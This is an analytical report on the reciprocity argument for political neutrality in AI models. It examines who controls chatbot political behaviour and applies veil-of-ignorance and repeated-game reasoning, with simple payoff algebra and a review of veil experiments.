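# Setting AI model values as if political rivals will control them next: the reciprocity argument for neutrality

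## Who sets a model's political behaviour, and what the reciprocity argument says

People put political questions to chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The answers depend partly on choices made by the companies that build the underlying AI models, the owners of those companies, and governments that buy from, investigate or regulate the companies. In this report, a lever is any means of changing a model's behaviour. To tilt a model is to use a lever to make the model favour one political side. Restraint means choosing not to tilt a model when one could.

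Control over a model's political behaviour changes hands, because presidents lose elections and companies get new owners. According to the reciprocity argument, whoever has that control now should therefore use it only in ways they would accept from a rival who has it next. In practice, this supports political neutrality, meaning not favouring one side of a contested question. A rule passes the role-reversal test if the people who wrote it would still accept it had their opponents written or enforced it.

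### How a model comes to its political answers

A developer begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next word across a large part of the text on the internet. The network picks up grammar and facts this way, along with the opinions of whoever wrote the text. The developer can choose its sources, and a contributor to Lawfare warned that a model trained mostly on politically polarised material will give polarised answers. But choosing data gives the developer only coarse control over a model's politics. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, said in a *Scaling Laws* podcast discussion (Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta, 2025) that nobody can easily put one view of diversity policy into, or remove it from, something like a hundred petabytes of text. He added that very large models, trained on much the same human output, tend to converge.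 Elon Musk, who owns xAI and wanted Grok to be an "anti-woke" chatbot, complained that liberal bias is hard to remove because the internet holds so much "woke" content, as the New York Times columnist Roose reported in *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here*.

After pretraining, the developer trains the model further, using human ratings and sample answers to bring its behaviour closer to a written description of how it should behave. OpenAI calls this document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its version a constitution. This report uses "value specification" for both the written rules and the behaviour that training produces from them. The two can differ. A company can edit a written rule in an afternoon, but Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Roose that controlling the many subtle answers a model gives under pressure is still "a leading-edge technical problem".

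The system prompt, which comes last, is a block of text that the developer or a business customer adds for the model to read with the user's message. A prompt is easy to change, and a vendor can sell the same model with one prompt to a federal agency and another to the public. Some of the most notorious political failures began with the prompt. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI had told it to be "maximally based", slang for holding strong opinions however troubling. xAI blamed outdated code, according to Michigan Public (2025). In early 2024 Google's Gemini had failed in the other direction, drawing Black and Asian Nazis. In *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* (Klein, 2026), Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein that this happened because Google was silently rewriting users' requests to include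 the word "diverse". Ball distinguished this from cases where the model itself had absorbed what he called a shoddy ethical system in training.

Whoever controls the model next can delete a slanted prompt in minutes, but a slant that developers have trained into the model lasts until somebody retrains or replaces it. Nobody may be sure where in the model that slant is.

### Who holds the levers

Developers control all of these levers directly, but who decides within a company is less settled than its organisation chart suggests. Ball told Klein that chief executives of leading AI companies cannot command their researchers like soldiers, because the researchers are scarce and can leave. A forceful owner can still overrule everyone. Renée DiResta of Georgetown University, speaking with Frazier and colleagues, recalled that Grok had been a fairly good fact-checker of posts on X, Musk's social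 network, but that its answers on subjects such as climate change angered some of X's users. Musk announced that Grok relied too much on certain sources and that xAI would fix this, and DiResta observed a marked shift in its answers on high-profile topics.

Governments mostly influence models indirectly, by giving companies reasons to change them, for example as buyers. In July 2025, shortly after four AI companies won Defense Department contracts worth as much as $200 million, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A purchasing condition can affect any of the layers. Analysts at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, wrote that a company trying to satisfy a government with its own views might instruct the model to deny the effects of climate change, have it treat the president's executive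 orders as authoritative, or train it on a slanted collection of articles.

American law gives the government considerable freedom as a buyer. Rozenshtein explained that a government may take a side when it speaks for itself, and that broadly the same applies to what it buys for its own use. He cited *Rust v. Sullivan*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision that let the government fund family-planning clinics on condition that they did not counsel patients about abortion. But that freedom has limits. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in FedScoop's *Vetting of ideological bias in AI models in new Trump plan* that the government may choose which services it buys, but may not use that power to punish a publisher because it dislikes the ideas in the AI services the publisher offers to the public.

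Officials can influence AI developers just by investigating them. House Republicans subpoenaed AI developers in March 2025 about possible collusion with the Biden administration to suppress right-wing speech. That July, Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, opened an inquiry into whether Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had trained their chatbots to give biased answers about Trump. Roose noted that critics call such pressure "jawboning".

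A government that can license or blacklist a company has a stronger form of influence over it. At the end of February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the United States had previously reserved for foreign firms such as Huawei. The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, not over how Claude discusses politics, though Trump did call Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Any official who can threaten a developer's existence over one policy can also do so over another, including how its model discusses politics.

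Finally, lawmakers can bind every developer at once, whether or not the government buys from them. In 2024 Colorado enacted a statute against "algorithmic discrimination", which some conservatives see as putting progressive ideas into AI by law. Late in 2025 Trump signed an order meant to stop states from regulating AI, and his adviser David Sacks defended it as a check on "woke" blue states. A critic complained in Compact's *On AI, Trump should support red states* that the first major target was not a blue state. Political power over AI can therefore be used against its holder's own allies even before a rival gains it.

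### Two ways control changes hands

Alternating control means that rivals hold the same power in turn. Elections transfer control of a government on a known timetable, usually between the same two parties, and the incoming side inherits the outgoing side's offices, contracts and legal theories. For example, the Biden administration agreed in 2024 to Anthropic's two restrictions in its military contract. The Trump administration kept them when it expanded the deal in July 2025, but within months its officials had decided that no vendor should impose such restrictions.

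The reciprocity argument applies more strongly to governments than to company owners. Companies change hands through sales, boardroom fights and new chief executives, on no fixed timetable, and nothing ensures that the next person in charge will have opposing politics. A founder can often pick a friendly buyer, but a president can't choose who wins the next election. Competition also limits the effect of one owner tilting a chatbot, because users can switch to another, whereas a federal purchasing clause applies to every vendor that wants federal business. The argument still applies to an owner whose company may end up with somebody hostile, and to one who invites the government to punish a competitor, since the competitor may have friends in the next government.

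### The argument in five premises

Commentators on AI have mostly stated fragments of the argument. The numbered version below is a reconstruction, written so that each step can be tested separately. The split into two versions that follows it is also a reconstruction.

1. The lever will pass to your rivals, or stands a serious chance of doing so.
2. Your use of it to tilt a model makes a rival's tilt easier or more likely.
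3. A rival's tilt costs you more than your own tilt gains you.
4. There is a workable neutral rule that both sides could follow.
5. Rivals will answer restraint with restraint.

Therefore you should decline to tilt, and use the lever only as the neutral rule allows.

The claim that one side's tilt helps the other's rests partly on the fact that administrations inherit their predecessors' enforcement tools. Once an agency has a contract clause, a testing office and a penalty, the next administration needs only to issue new instructions. Vague wording gives it more discretion. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* invoked Justice Antonin Scalia's warning that vagueness in law can invite arbitrary power. That power may grow further if companies don't object. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Roose that perhaps nobody would challenge Trump's 2025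 order even if it violated the First Amendment. In that case, no court would set limits on the power. Opponents have already invoked the rule while Trump is in office. The Lawfare contributor recounted that a coalition of civil society groups told the White House budget office that the government's use of Grok violated Trump's own demand for neutral AI.

Refusing to build a means of steering a model's politics may slow down a determined successor, who must then build it, without making that successor any less determined. A person can therefore believe that restraint would delay a rival and still doubt that the rival would show restraint in return.

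The premise about losses and gains deserves more attention. Some evidence supports it, because heavy-handed tilting works badly. Ball argued that crude political instructions degrade a model, and Grok's conduct in July 2025 supports his claim, so the side doing the tilting may gain little. This does not apply to a skilful tilt that users never notice. Many specialists doubt that a workable neutral rule exists. Rumman Chowdhury, who once led machine-learning ethics at Twitter, told the Washington Post's Oremus (2025), in *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means*, that political neutrality for an AI model is "not a thing". Rozenshtein takes the milder position that strict neutrality is impossible, but a broad tolerance of many views is feasible and probably desirable. The reciprocity argument needs only this tolerance, provided that both parties would accept it.

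The argument has two versions, which use these premises differently. In the first, you choose a rule for setting a model's political behaviour from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing whether you or your rivals will control it. This version works only if rivals have a real chance of taking control, their tilt would hurt more than yours would help, and a neutral rule is workable. It does not assume that rivals are decent, because it concerns which rule is acceptable, not what anyone will do. The claim that one tilt encourages the next matters little here, except as a selfish reason to keep the rule when nobody enforces it.

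The other version concerns rivals who deal with each other repeatedly, and it needs all five premises. Each side refrains from tilting models in its own favour in the expectation that the other will do the same. If the other side tilts them anyway, the side that held back gets nothing in return.

### One clause, two administrations

Suppose an administration adds a clause to every federal chatbot contract requiring the model to follow official guidance on questions of sex and gender. The guidance is that there are two sexes, fixed at birth, and that gender identity is a mistaken idea. The agency may cancel the contract if tests show that the model doesn't follow the guidance. Vendors comply by adding a paragraph to the system prompt, and they keep their contracts.

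Four years later the other party wins. It keeps the clause but rewrites the guidance to state that gender identity is real and that the earlier account was prejudice. The vendors edit the same paragraph. Supporters of the first administration find a veterans' benefits chatbot telling them that they are bigots. They object that government has no business imposing an official truth on a machine, although their own lawyers spent four years arguing that it does.

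If the first administration had instead asked for, say, a fair description of the main positions and of the law that currently binds the agency, its successor would have inherited that. The successor could still have biased the model, but it would have had to write the clause itself and take the blame for it.

A little algebra shows how much the argument asks for. Let *g* be what the first side gains from a term of tilting and *c* what it loses from a term of the rival's tilt. Let *p* be the chance that the rival takes over next, *a* the chance that the rival then tilts if the first side did, and *b* the chance that the rival tilts even after restraint. Counting one term for each side, tilting is worth *g* − *pac* and restraint is worth −*pbc*. Restraint is the better choice when

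*p*(*a* − *b*)*c* > *g*.

In an invented example, a side has an even chance of losing power, and its rival tilts nine times in ten after provocation and four times in ten without it. Restraint is then worthwhile only if the loss *c* is more than four times the gain *g*, so it is not enough that a rival's tilt would hurt more. If the rival always retaliates and always returns restraint, the loss need only be more than twice the gain. If the rival's behaviour doesn't depend on what the first side does, *a* equals *b* and restraint is not worthwhile, however large the loss.

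Neutrality is easier to justify as a rule chosen behind the veil than as one side's restraint, because a rule binds both sides. If each side has even odds of being the holder, gains *g* when it tilts the model, and loses *c* when its rival does, a rule that lets either holder tilt is worth half of *g* minus half of *c*. A rule that lets neither tilt is worth zero, so it is better whenever *c* is larger than *g*. This calculation makes the large assumption that both sides obey the rule.

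### Other reasons for neutrality

Many people favour neutral models for reasons unrelated to political rivals. Some think a model used by so many people should leave them to make up their own minds. Companies want customers from both parties. Klein suggested that OpenAI hopes both Republicans and Democrats can use its products, and Rozenshtein observed that most users do not want a divisive ideology pushed on them. Others care about accuracy and see political slant as a source of error.

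Respect for users and accuracy would count against tilting a model even for a party certain to hold power forever, whereas the self-interested form of the reciprocity argument would not apply to that party. These reasons can also conflict. DiResta raised the false belief, common on parts of the right, that vaccines cause autism. Accuracy requires a flat denial, but a company concerned about sales might prefer a vague answer. Under the reciprocity argument, the right response depends on whether both sides could accept a general rule that models should follow the evidence, even when one of them dislikes a particular result.

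### Who has made the argument about AI

The nearest thing to a full statement of the reciprocity argument comes from the free-market right. In *Trump's woke AI efforts should focus on the real problem*, published after the July 2025 order, the think tank R Street warned of confusion "as definitions shift from administration to administration", with each party targeting different speech. It said undefined terms such as "top-down" and "bias" leave "this and future administrations" wide leeway, and called federal judgments about ideological bias a potentially "dangerous precedent". These warnings cover both the transfer of power to the next administration and the way one administration's actions make that power easier for the next to use. But the same article recommends using federal funding to press states out of "woke" AI laws, and doesn't discuss what a Democratic administration might do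 to Texas by the same method.

An Associated Press story, reposted by FIPA as *Trump's order to block woke AI in government encourages tech giants*, reported that some people who thought Biden had gone too far on diversity, equity and inclusion also feared the order would set a bad precedent for future governments. The American Bazaar, a small news outlet, suggested that later administrations of either party might feel pressure to follow that precedent. Mackenzie Arnold, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, a nonpartisan think tank, told Oremus that the text was "pretty reasonable" but that the order would set a "bad precedent" if enforcement turned into ideological pressure.

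Klein, a liberal, offered the clearest role-reversal test in *The AI laden future we feared is already here*, his March 2026 article on the Anthropic dispute. He noted that the Pentagon had just agreed to use Musk's Grok in classified systems, and that Musk openly wants to move American politics his way. He asked whether Gavin Newsom or Josh Shapiro, both Democratic governors, would be right, if elected president in 2028, to declare Grok a supply-chain risk and ban it from government and from every government contractor. Klein said he had no easy answers, but he thought it axiomatic that government should not destroy companies over perceived ideological disagreements.

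Ball, who drafted much of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Klein he expected such attacks on companies to continue: "We're just going to keep doing this over and over again." His Hyperdimensional essay *Clawed* argues that an executive who can count only on the current term has an incentive to force through every goal as fast as possible, and that each administration has been more arbitrary than the last. He had made a related point to Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast. He said a central regulator set up to guard against AI catastrophes could end up serving teachers' unions, actors or therapists protecting their jobs, so "let's not give the other side ammunition". By "the other side" he meant interest groups rather than a party, but the reasoning is similar.

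Ball, however, proposes a variety of models rather than neutrality. He wants private companies to build many models with different philosophies, and he wants the government not to define what good values for a model are. This would remove officials' power over models' values altogether, which is sensible if one expects them to misuse it whoever wins. Neither Ball, Klein nor R Street argues that Democrats would hold back if Republicans did.

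## The argument from not knowing who will hold power

Suppose two parties must agree on a rule before an election. The rule will either let the winner tilt AI models in its own favour or forbid both parties from doing so, and it cannot be changed afterwards. According to the veil-of-ignorance version of the reciprocity argument, both parties should choose neutrality, because neither knows which of them will win. The strength of this argument depends on how unsure the parties are, what they stand to gain and lose, and how a sensible person chooses without knowing the outcome.

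### One choice, made once

Let *p* be the chance that your own side will hold the lever (in the earlier contract example, *p* was the rival's chance). Tilting gains you *g* if your side holds the lever and costs you *l* if your rivals do. Neutrality is worth 0. A rule that lets the holder tilt is then worth

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*,

and neutrality is the better rule whenever

*p* < *l*/(*g* + *l*).

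If a rival's tilt hurts a party twice as much as its own tilt helps it, so that *g* = 1 and *l* = 2, the threshold is a 2/3 chance of winning. At even odds, letting the winner tilt is worth −0.5 to the party. At a 60% chance of winning, it is worth −0.2, so the party still prefers neutrality, but at 70% it is worth +0.1. The more confident a party is of winning, the larger the loss must be relative to the gain for it to prefer neutrality. At 80%, the loss has to be more than four times the gain.

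Both parties have to accept the rule, and their true chances of winning add up to one. If each party gains 1 by winning and loses 2 when its rival wins, both will choose neutrality only if each has between a 1/3 and a 2/3 chance of winning. This range narrows as the loss shrinks towards the size of the gain, and it disappears when the two are equal. Wishful thinking can also prevent agreement. If the election is a coin toss but each party puts its own chance at 70%, both will reject a rule that would benefit them both.

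Valuing neutrality at zero may be too generous, because neutral models could have drawbacks of their own, such as giving vague answers where a clear one would help. If neutrality is instead worth −*n*, the threshold falls to (*l* − *n*)/(*g* + *l*). In the same example, setting *n* to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2, and then no odds would make both parties strictly prefer neutrality.

### Equal odds or the worst case

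The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose if they did not know which place in society they would occupy. Harsanyi (1953) gave an early version in *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking*, where the chooser has an equal chance of ending up as anyone and so picks whatever makes people best off on average. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, an online essay, quotes his conclusion that a rational chooser must rank societies by the "arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals in the society".

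For an evenly divided country, Harsanyi's method gives the calculation above with *p* = 1/2. He would recommend neutrality if a rival's tilt hurts more than one's own helps. If the gain were 2 and the loss 1, he would let the winner tilt the model, since the average person would gain 0.5.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls assumed that his choosers do not know the odds of each outcome. He argued that they would follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −*l* under a rule that permits tilting and 0 under neutrality. Maximin therefore favours neutrality whenever a rival's tilt does any harm, however much one would gain from one's own tilt. Someone who accepts maximin does not need the premise that losses exceed gains.

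Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, objected that maximin leads to absurd decisions. If tilting the model benefited the winners by 1,000 and harmed the losers by 1, maximin would still forbid it. A follower of Rawls can reply that the losses here are unlikely to be trivial, because the losing side would get slanted answers about elections and its own rights.

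*The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists two further rules for choosing when the odds are unknown. Regret here means the gap between what you got and the best you could have had, and minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Hurwicz's rule weights the best and worst outcomes according to how optimistic you are. The four rules give these results:

| Rule | Gain 1, loss 2 | Gain 2, loss 1 |
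|---|---|---|
| Equal odds (Harsanyi) | Neutrality | Tilting |
| Maximin (Rawls) | Neutrality | Neutrality |
| Minimax regret | Neutrality | Tilting |
| Hurwicz | Neutrality if the best outcome gets a weight below 2/3 | Neutrality if the best outcome gets a weight below 1/3 |

If people would lose more from a rival tilting the model's values than they would gain from their own side doing so, only those who are clearly optimistic about their side's chances would let the winner tilt them. If they would gain more than they would lose, the case for neutrality depends on Rawls's cautious focus on the worst outcome, or on pessimism about their side's chances.

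Mathematics can't settle which rule to use. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Harsanyi and Rawls held different moral ideals and that neither made a technical mistake. Harsanyi wanted an impersonal point of view, in which everyone's welfare is added together. Rawls wanted terms that free people could accept from one another, which is closer to reciprocity between parties.

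Rawls was also choosing principles for a society's main institutions, and he did not mean people to apply maximin to each government contract. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* notes a dispute over whether those institutions include private companies or only bodies with legal power to coerce. His argument therefore applies more clearly to a government's powers than to a company owner's.

### When the uncertainty is real

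In *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962) relied on ignorance that people really have, rather than the imagined ignorance used by Harsanyi and Rawls. Their sixth chapter, online at Econlib as *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, concerns people choosing rules for a long series of later decisions. None of them can tell whether they will win or lose any particular decision. Each expects to win some and lose others, so self-interest leads each to favour rules that work well for everyone. Buchanan and Tullock compare them to players who discuss the rules of a game before playing it.

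Buchanan called this a "veil of uncertainty", according to The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017). He wanted unanimous agreement on the basic rules, because only unanimity ensures that nobody has a political order forced on them.

Buchanan and Tullock also worked out when a rational person would support a rule that favours their own side. That person must be able to foresee the issues and how a general rule would settle them, must dislike some of the results, and must know of another rule that would give better ones. The gain must outweigh any loss on other issues, and everyone else must agree to the biased rule.

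A party in office can name issues on which it would like to tilt a model, such as gender or climate change, and can guess what a neutral model would say. The main obstacle to a biased rule is therefore the need for everyone's agreement, but no such requirement protects AI models. A president can add a clause to federal contracts, and an owner can rewrite a system prompt, without their opponents' consent.

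In *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, the legal scholar Vermeule (2001) asks how a constitution can create uncertainty for officials who know who they are. He gives the example of a stock-market regulator who must put her shares in a blind trust, so she can't tell which decision would make her richer.

Vermeule identified four ways for a constitution to create similar uncertainty. It can require lawmakers to legislate only for future conduct, so they can't target what their enemies have already done. It can require them to write in general terms, so that a law may apply to their friends too. For AI models, a ban on disparaging "the president" would also protect the next president, unlike a ban that named the current one. A constitution can also make decisions last a long time or take effect late, so that lawmakers find it hard to predict how those decisions will affect their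 own interests.

Vermeule doubted that durability would achieve much, because officials care more about the near future. This is a serious problem for a party already in office. On the one-shot figures, if a binding neutral rule starts today, the party immediately loses its gain of 1 and then, at even odds, avoids an average loss of 0.5 in each later term. If it values later terms as much as the present one, the rule must last at least three further terms to be worth accepting. If it values each term at less than two-thirds of the one before, the rule is never worth accepting, however long it lasts.

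Later officials can also reinterpret an inconvenient rule. Vermeule considers the suggestion that Republicans, when impeaching a Democratic president in 1998, had reason to read the Constitution moderately because Democrats might later use a less moderate reading against them. He replies that Republican moderation would be merely "unilateral disarmament" if Democrats could explain the precedent away.

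Delaying the start of a rule deals with the impatience better. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment stops a change in congressional pay from taking effect until after the next House election, so a member who votes for a rise may be giving it to the rival who takes the seat. Lawmakers could likewise write a rule on the politics of federal chatbots that begins after the next presidential inauguration. The party in office would then give up nothing now, and because all the gains and losses would come later, it should accept neutrality whenever its chance of winning is below 2/3, however impatient it is.

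Timing can help even without a formal delay. Vermeule cites a senator who in 1886 recommended settling the rules for counting electoral votes early in an administration, "when no party advantage can be derived from our decision".

Delay forces people to write the rule before they know what it will govern. Vermeule warns that delaying all legislation by ten years could be disastrous, since the laws in force would always come from legislators who knew too little. Even four years is a long time in AI. The party in office could also freely tilt models in its own favor until the rule took effect.

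Most of the constitutional rules Vermeule describes bind Congress, and hardly any bind presidents. He attributes this to the Framers' fear of an overactive legislature and their wish for an energetic executive. Yet a government influences AI models largely through purchasing, investigations and blacklisting, which are mostly executive powers. Ordinary statutes provide some of the missing limits. Vermeule mentions the Administrative Procedure Act, which discourages agencies from treating like cases differently or making rules retroactively.

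### The party that is sure of winning

A party that is unsure whether it will hold power has a selfish reason to favor neutrality, but that reason weakens as the party grows more confident. If it is certain to hold power (*p* = 1), permission to tilt is worth *g* and neutrality is worth nothing. Buchanan and Tullock accepted this, writing that members of a dominant group that holds power would never, on economic grounds alone, adopt rules giving others an equal part in government. They added that their analysis has little relevance to a society divided into fixed camps, one of which has a clear advantage when the rules are written. Committed partisans know which camp they are in, so they can be unsure only about who will win the next election. A party that has governed for decades and expects to continue may have almost no such uncertainty.

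Imagining that you don't know who will hold power gives you a moral reason for neutrality, even if your party is confident of winning. Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, you don't know whether you support the party that always wins or the one that always loses. If one party is sure to win, the prospect of being its opponent is even worse. The dominant party therefore still has to ask whether its supporters would accept how it sets AI models' values if they were on the other side.

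Harsanyi would give a slightly different answer, because his chooser has an equal chance of being any person. Suppose the country is evenly split, but one party can't lose because of how officials drew the electoral districts. If tilting the model gives that party's supporters a gain of 1 and its opponents a loss of 2, the chooser picks neutrality, having even odds of being on either side. If three-quarters of the people support the party, however, letting it tilt the model is worth 0.75 − 0.5, or +0.25, to the average person, so Harsanyi would permit it. Rawls's method would still protect the remaining quarter.

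The moral reason can influence a party only if the party cares about justifying its conduct to opponents. A party that lacks this concern still has a selfish reason to favor neutrality if it might lose the next election. Neither reason works on a party that is both sure of winning and indifferent to its opponents.

### Applying the veil to AI

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) proposes the veil of ignorance as one way to choose principles for AI. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, asks what principles people would choose if they knew neither their place in society nor their own moral beliefs. He argues against trying to find the true moral theory and build it into machines, because reasonable people would still disagree about it, and building it in would impose some people's values on the rest. The veil suits the political case because people behind it don't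 know whether they will turn out to be conservative or progressive.

Gabriel thought these people would probably want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggested that they would value human control and might want AI to benefit the worst-off most. He didn't include political neutrality, which could conflict with helping the worst-off, because a model built to put the poorest first would probably take a side on taxes and welfare. Gabriel also expected people to choose different principles for different kinds of AI, such as a personal assistant, a company's product or a public service. They might therefore want stricter neutrality from a benefits agency's chatbot than from one that users can easily replace.

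Gabriel later tested the device with Weidinger, McKee and colleagues in five online experiments, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (2023). They recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom and kept the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees in separate fields, some much richer than others. The other three members were computer-controlled bots, although in most of the studies participants believed the bots were people. Each participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping with the harvest. The assistant could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those in the richer fields, or it could help the most disadvantaged. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and the others chose afterwards.

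Participants behind the veil told the assistant to help the disadvantaged more often than other participants did. The odds ratios below show how many times greater their odds of doing so were.

| Study | People recruited | Set-up | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description of the harvest | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Same, with the plan registered in advance | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Game played in real time | 2.2 |
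| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Principles called only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

The two large studies give the most reliable estimates. The figure of 9.3 is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6). In the fifth study, participants saw charts of the results but no verbal description of the principles. The researchers suggested that people may reason less effectively about morality without such a description. However, participants behind the veil still mentioned fairness more often than others did. The phrase "most disadvantaged" may instead have prompted sympathy in the other studies. The fifth study was also small, so it could have missed a modest effect.

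The researchers then offered participants a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged now stood to gain by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. If the same happened in politics, a party that agreed to neutrality before an election might keep to it after winning. But the veil had no such effect on people who had chosen the largest total harvest. In that group, 29% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 33% of those who had known their field.

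Political orientation hardly predicted what people chose behind the veil. In the first study, it explained at most 2.5% of the variation, while attitudes to risk explained 6.5% and whether people mentioned fairness explained 51.2%. Weidinger and colleagues take this as a sign that the veil can help people with different politics agree. The fairness figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants explained their choice after making it, and "fairness" is the obvious word for helping the disadvantaged.

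These experiments are only indirect evidence about political neutrality. Participants chose between two ways of sharing out trees, and a neutral model wasn't an option. They didn't know which field they had, but they knew their own moral and political beliefs, which Gabriel's veil would hide. The stake was a harvesting bonus of at most £1.50. The researchers left open whether people would choose differently if one of them already owned the AI system, which is roughly the position of a party in office.

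The researchers acknowledged in PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) that they had tested only a harvesting scenario, and said they wanted to see the work repeated across regions and cultures. Many earlier experiments on the veil, outside AI, found that it led people to favour the worst-off, but Frohlich and colleagues found support for a compromise that guarantees everyone a minimum and then raises the total.

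### Hidden facts, disputed harms and majorities

One objection is that a veil thick enough to hide people's politics would also hide what is true. Someone who might turn out to believe vaccines cause autism could want models to treat the question as open. But the choosers in Rawls's thought experiment keep their general knowledge of social science and psychology, as Philopedia's *Veil of Ignorance* explains. If they can keep medical knowledge too, they know what the research on vaccines found and are unaware only of their own allegiances. They would have good reason to want models that report well-supported findings, including unwelcome ones. People who don't know who will win a real election also keep their knowledge of the facts.

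The difficulty returns when parties disagree about which experts to trust, because someone must decide what counts as general knowledge. They could agree on a standard of evidence before knowing what it will show. This is more promising for new questions than for old ones like vaccines or climate change, where everyone already knows which side the usual scientific standards would support. A modest defence of the veil in *Unit 5*, a textbook chapter from Oklahoma State University, also applies here. The chapter accepts that the veil can lead people to ignore too much of the real world, but argues that looking at a question from other points of view still helps correct their bias.

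A second objection is that the parties disagree about what counts as harm. This matters little to the selfish argument, because each party measures gains and losses by its own values, and neutrality only has to be better than the alternative for both. It is a greater problem for Harsanyi, who has to add together the welfare of people with opposed values. The objection is strongest where one side regards neutrality as a harm in itself. Someone who believes that abortion is killing may think that a balanced answer about it contributes to deaths. That person would give neutrality a value far below zero, which lowers the threshold calculated earlier.

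Gabriel bases a reply on Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same rule for different reasons and keep their other beliefs. An opponent of abortion might accept a balanced model because the likely alternative is one that a pro-choice government controls. But Gabriel warns that people can agree on a word such as "fairness" while meaning different things by it. He cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that found convergence on five principles but substantial disagreement about what they meant and how to apply them. Two parties could likewise agree on "neutrality" but disagree about what it requires.

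The third objection is that people behind the veil might prefer to let a majority decide what values a model should have. Gabriel notes that voting treats people as equals and shows that they have actually endorsed a principle, whereas the veil shows only what they might have endorsed.

Harsanyi's rule favors majorities less than the objection implies. Suppose every citizen gains 1 when a model takes their side and loses 2 when it takes the other side. Harsanyi's chooser would then let the model side with a majority only if it included more than two-thirds of people. Siding with a party that has 55% support would leave the average person worse off by 0.35 (0.55 − 0.9 = −0.35). The rule would therefore allow models to take sides on questions where agreement is broad and keep them neutral where the country is closely divided. Rawls's rule would protect even a small minority.

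Buchanan and Tullock also saw no special reason to set the threshold for a decision at 51%. Requiring more people to agree reduces the harm that others can do to you, but it makes decisions slower and harder to reach. They concluded that people would demand wider agreement where a decision could hurt them badly. By that reasoning, the more influence AI models have over politics, the closer to unanimity a society should come before allowing anyone to give them a political slant. Unanimity would let any one person block a decision, so the parties would still need a default for questions they can't agree on. Neutrality could be that default, and a majority could vote to adopt it.

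## The argument from repeated dealings between rivals

A party in office can have a reason not to tilt AI models in its own favor even if no rule binds it and it has no wish to justify itself to its opponents. It expects to lose office one day to a rival who remembers what it did. In this version of the reciprocity argument, each side restrains itself in exchange for the other's restraint later. No one else enforces the bargain, so it lasts only while each side gains more by keeping it than by breaking it.

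### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists usually study such bargains through the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets the highest payoff, *T*, and the cooperator gets the lowest, *S*. If both cooperate, each gets *R*. If both defect, each gets *P*, which is worse than *R* but better than *S*. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both end up with *P* when they could have had *R*.

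Repetition can change this, as the political scientist Robert Axelrod (2000) explained in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*. If the players don't know when the game will end, each can base its next move on what the other has done. The best-known strategy that does this is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Let *w* be how much a player values the next round relative to the present one. If *w* is greater than both (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) and (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), a player whose opponent plays tit for tat can't do better than to play it too. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two fractions are 1/2 and 2/3, so *w* must be above 2/3.

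The weight *w* reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round, which may be large with AI. Suppose a party values each term 10% less than the one before, and thinks there is a 30% chance per term that the technology will change so much that today's ways of setting model values no longer matter. Its weight on the next term is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63.

Politics also differs from the standard game because only one side holds a given power at a time. A party harmed by a tilt can't respond until it returns to office. Axelrod described a similar situation as a "single resource" game, in which only one player at a time needs help and neither controls when. His example was lending money to someone who may later lend to you. He knew of no systematic study of that game, but he thought it reasonable to suppose that reciprocity can work whatever the order of moves, if the payoffs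 are favourable and the players care enough about the future.

### Parties that take turns in office

Economists have modelled parties in this position more directly, starting with Alesina (1988) in *Credibility and policy convergence in a two-party system with rational voters*. In his model, two parties choose a policy on a single scale, such as left to right. Each party has a favourite point, and its loss grows with the square of the distance between that point and the actual policy. Moving towards the opponent wins votes, but a party can't bind itself to keep its promises, and voters know this.

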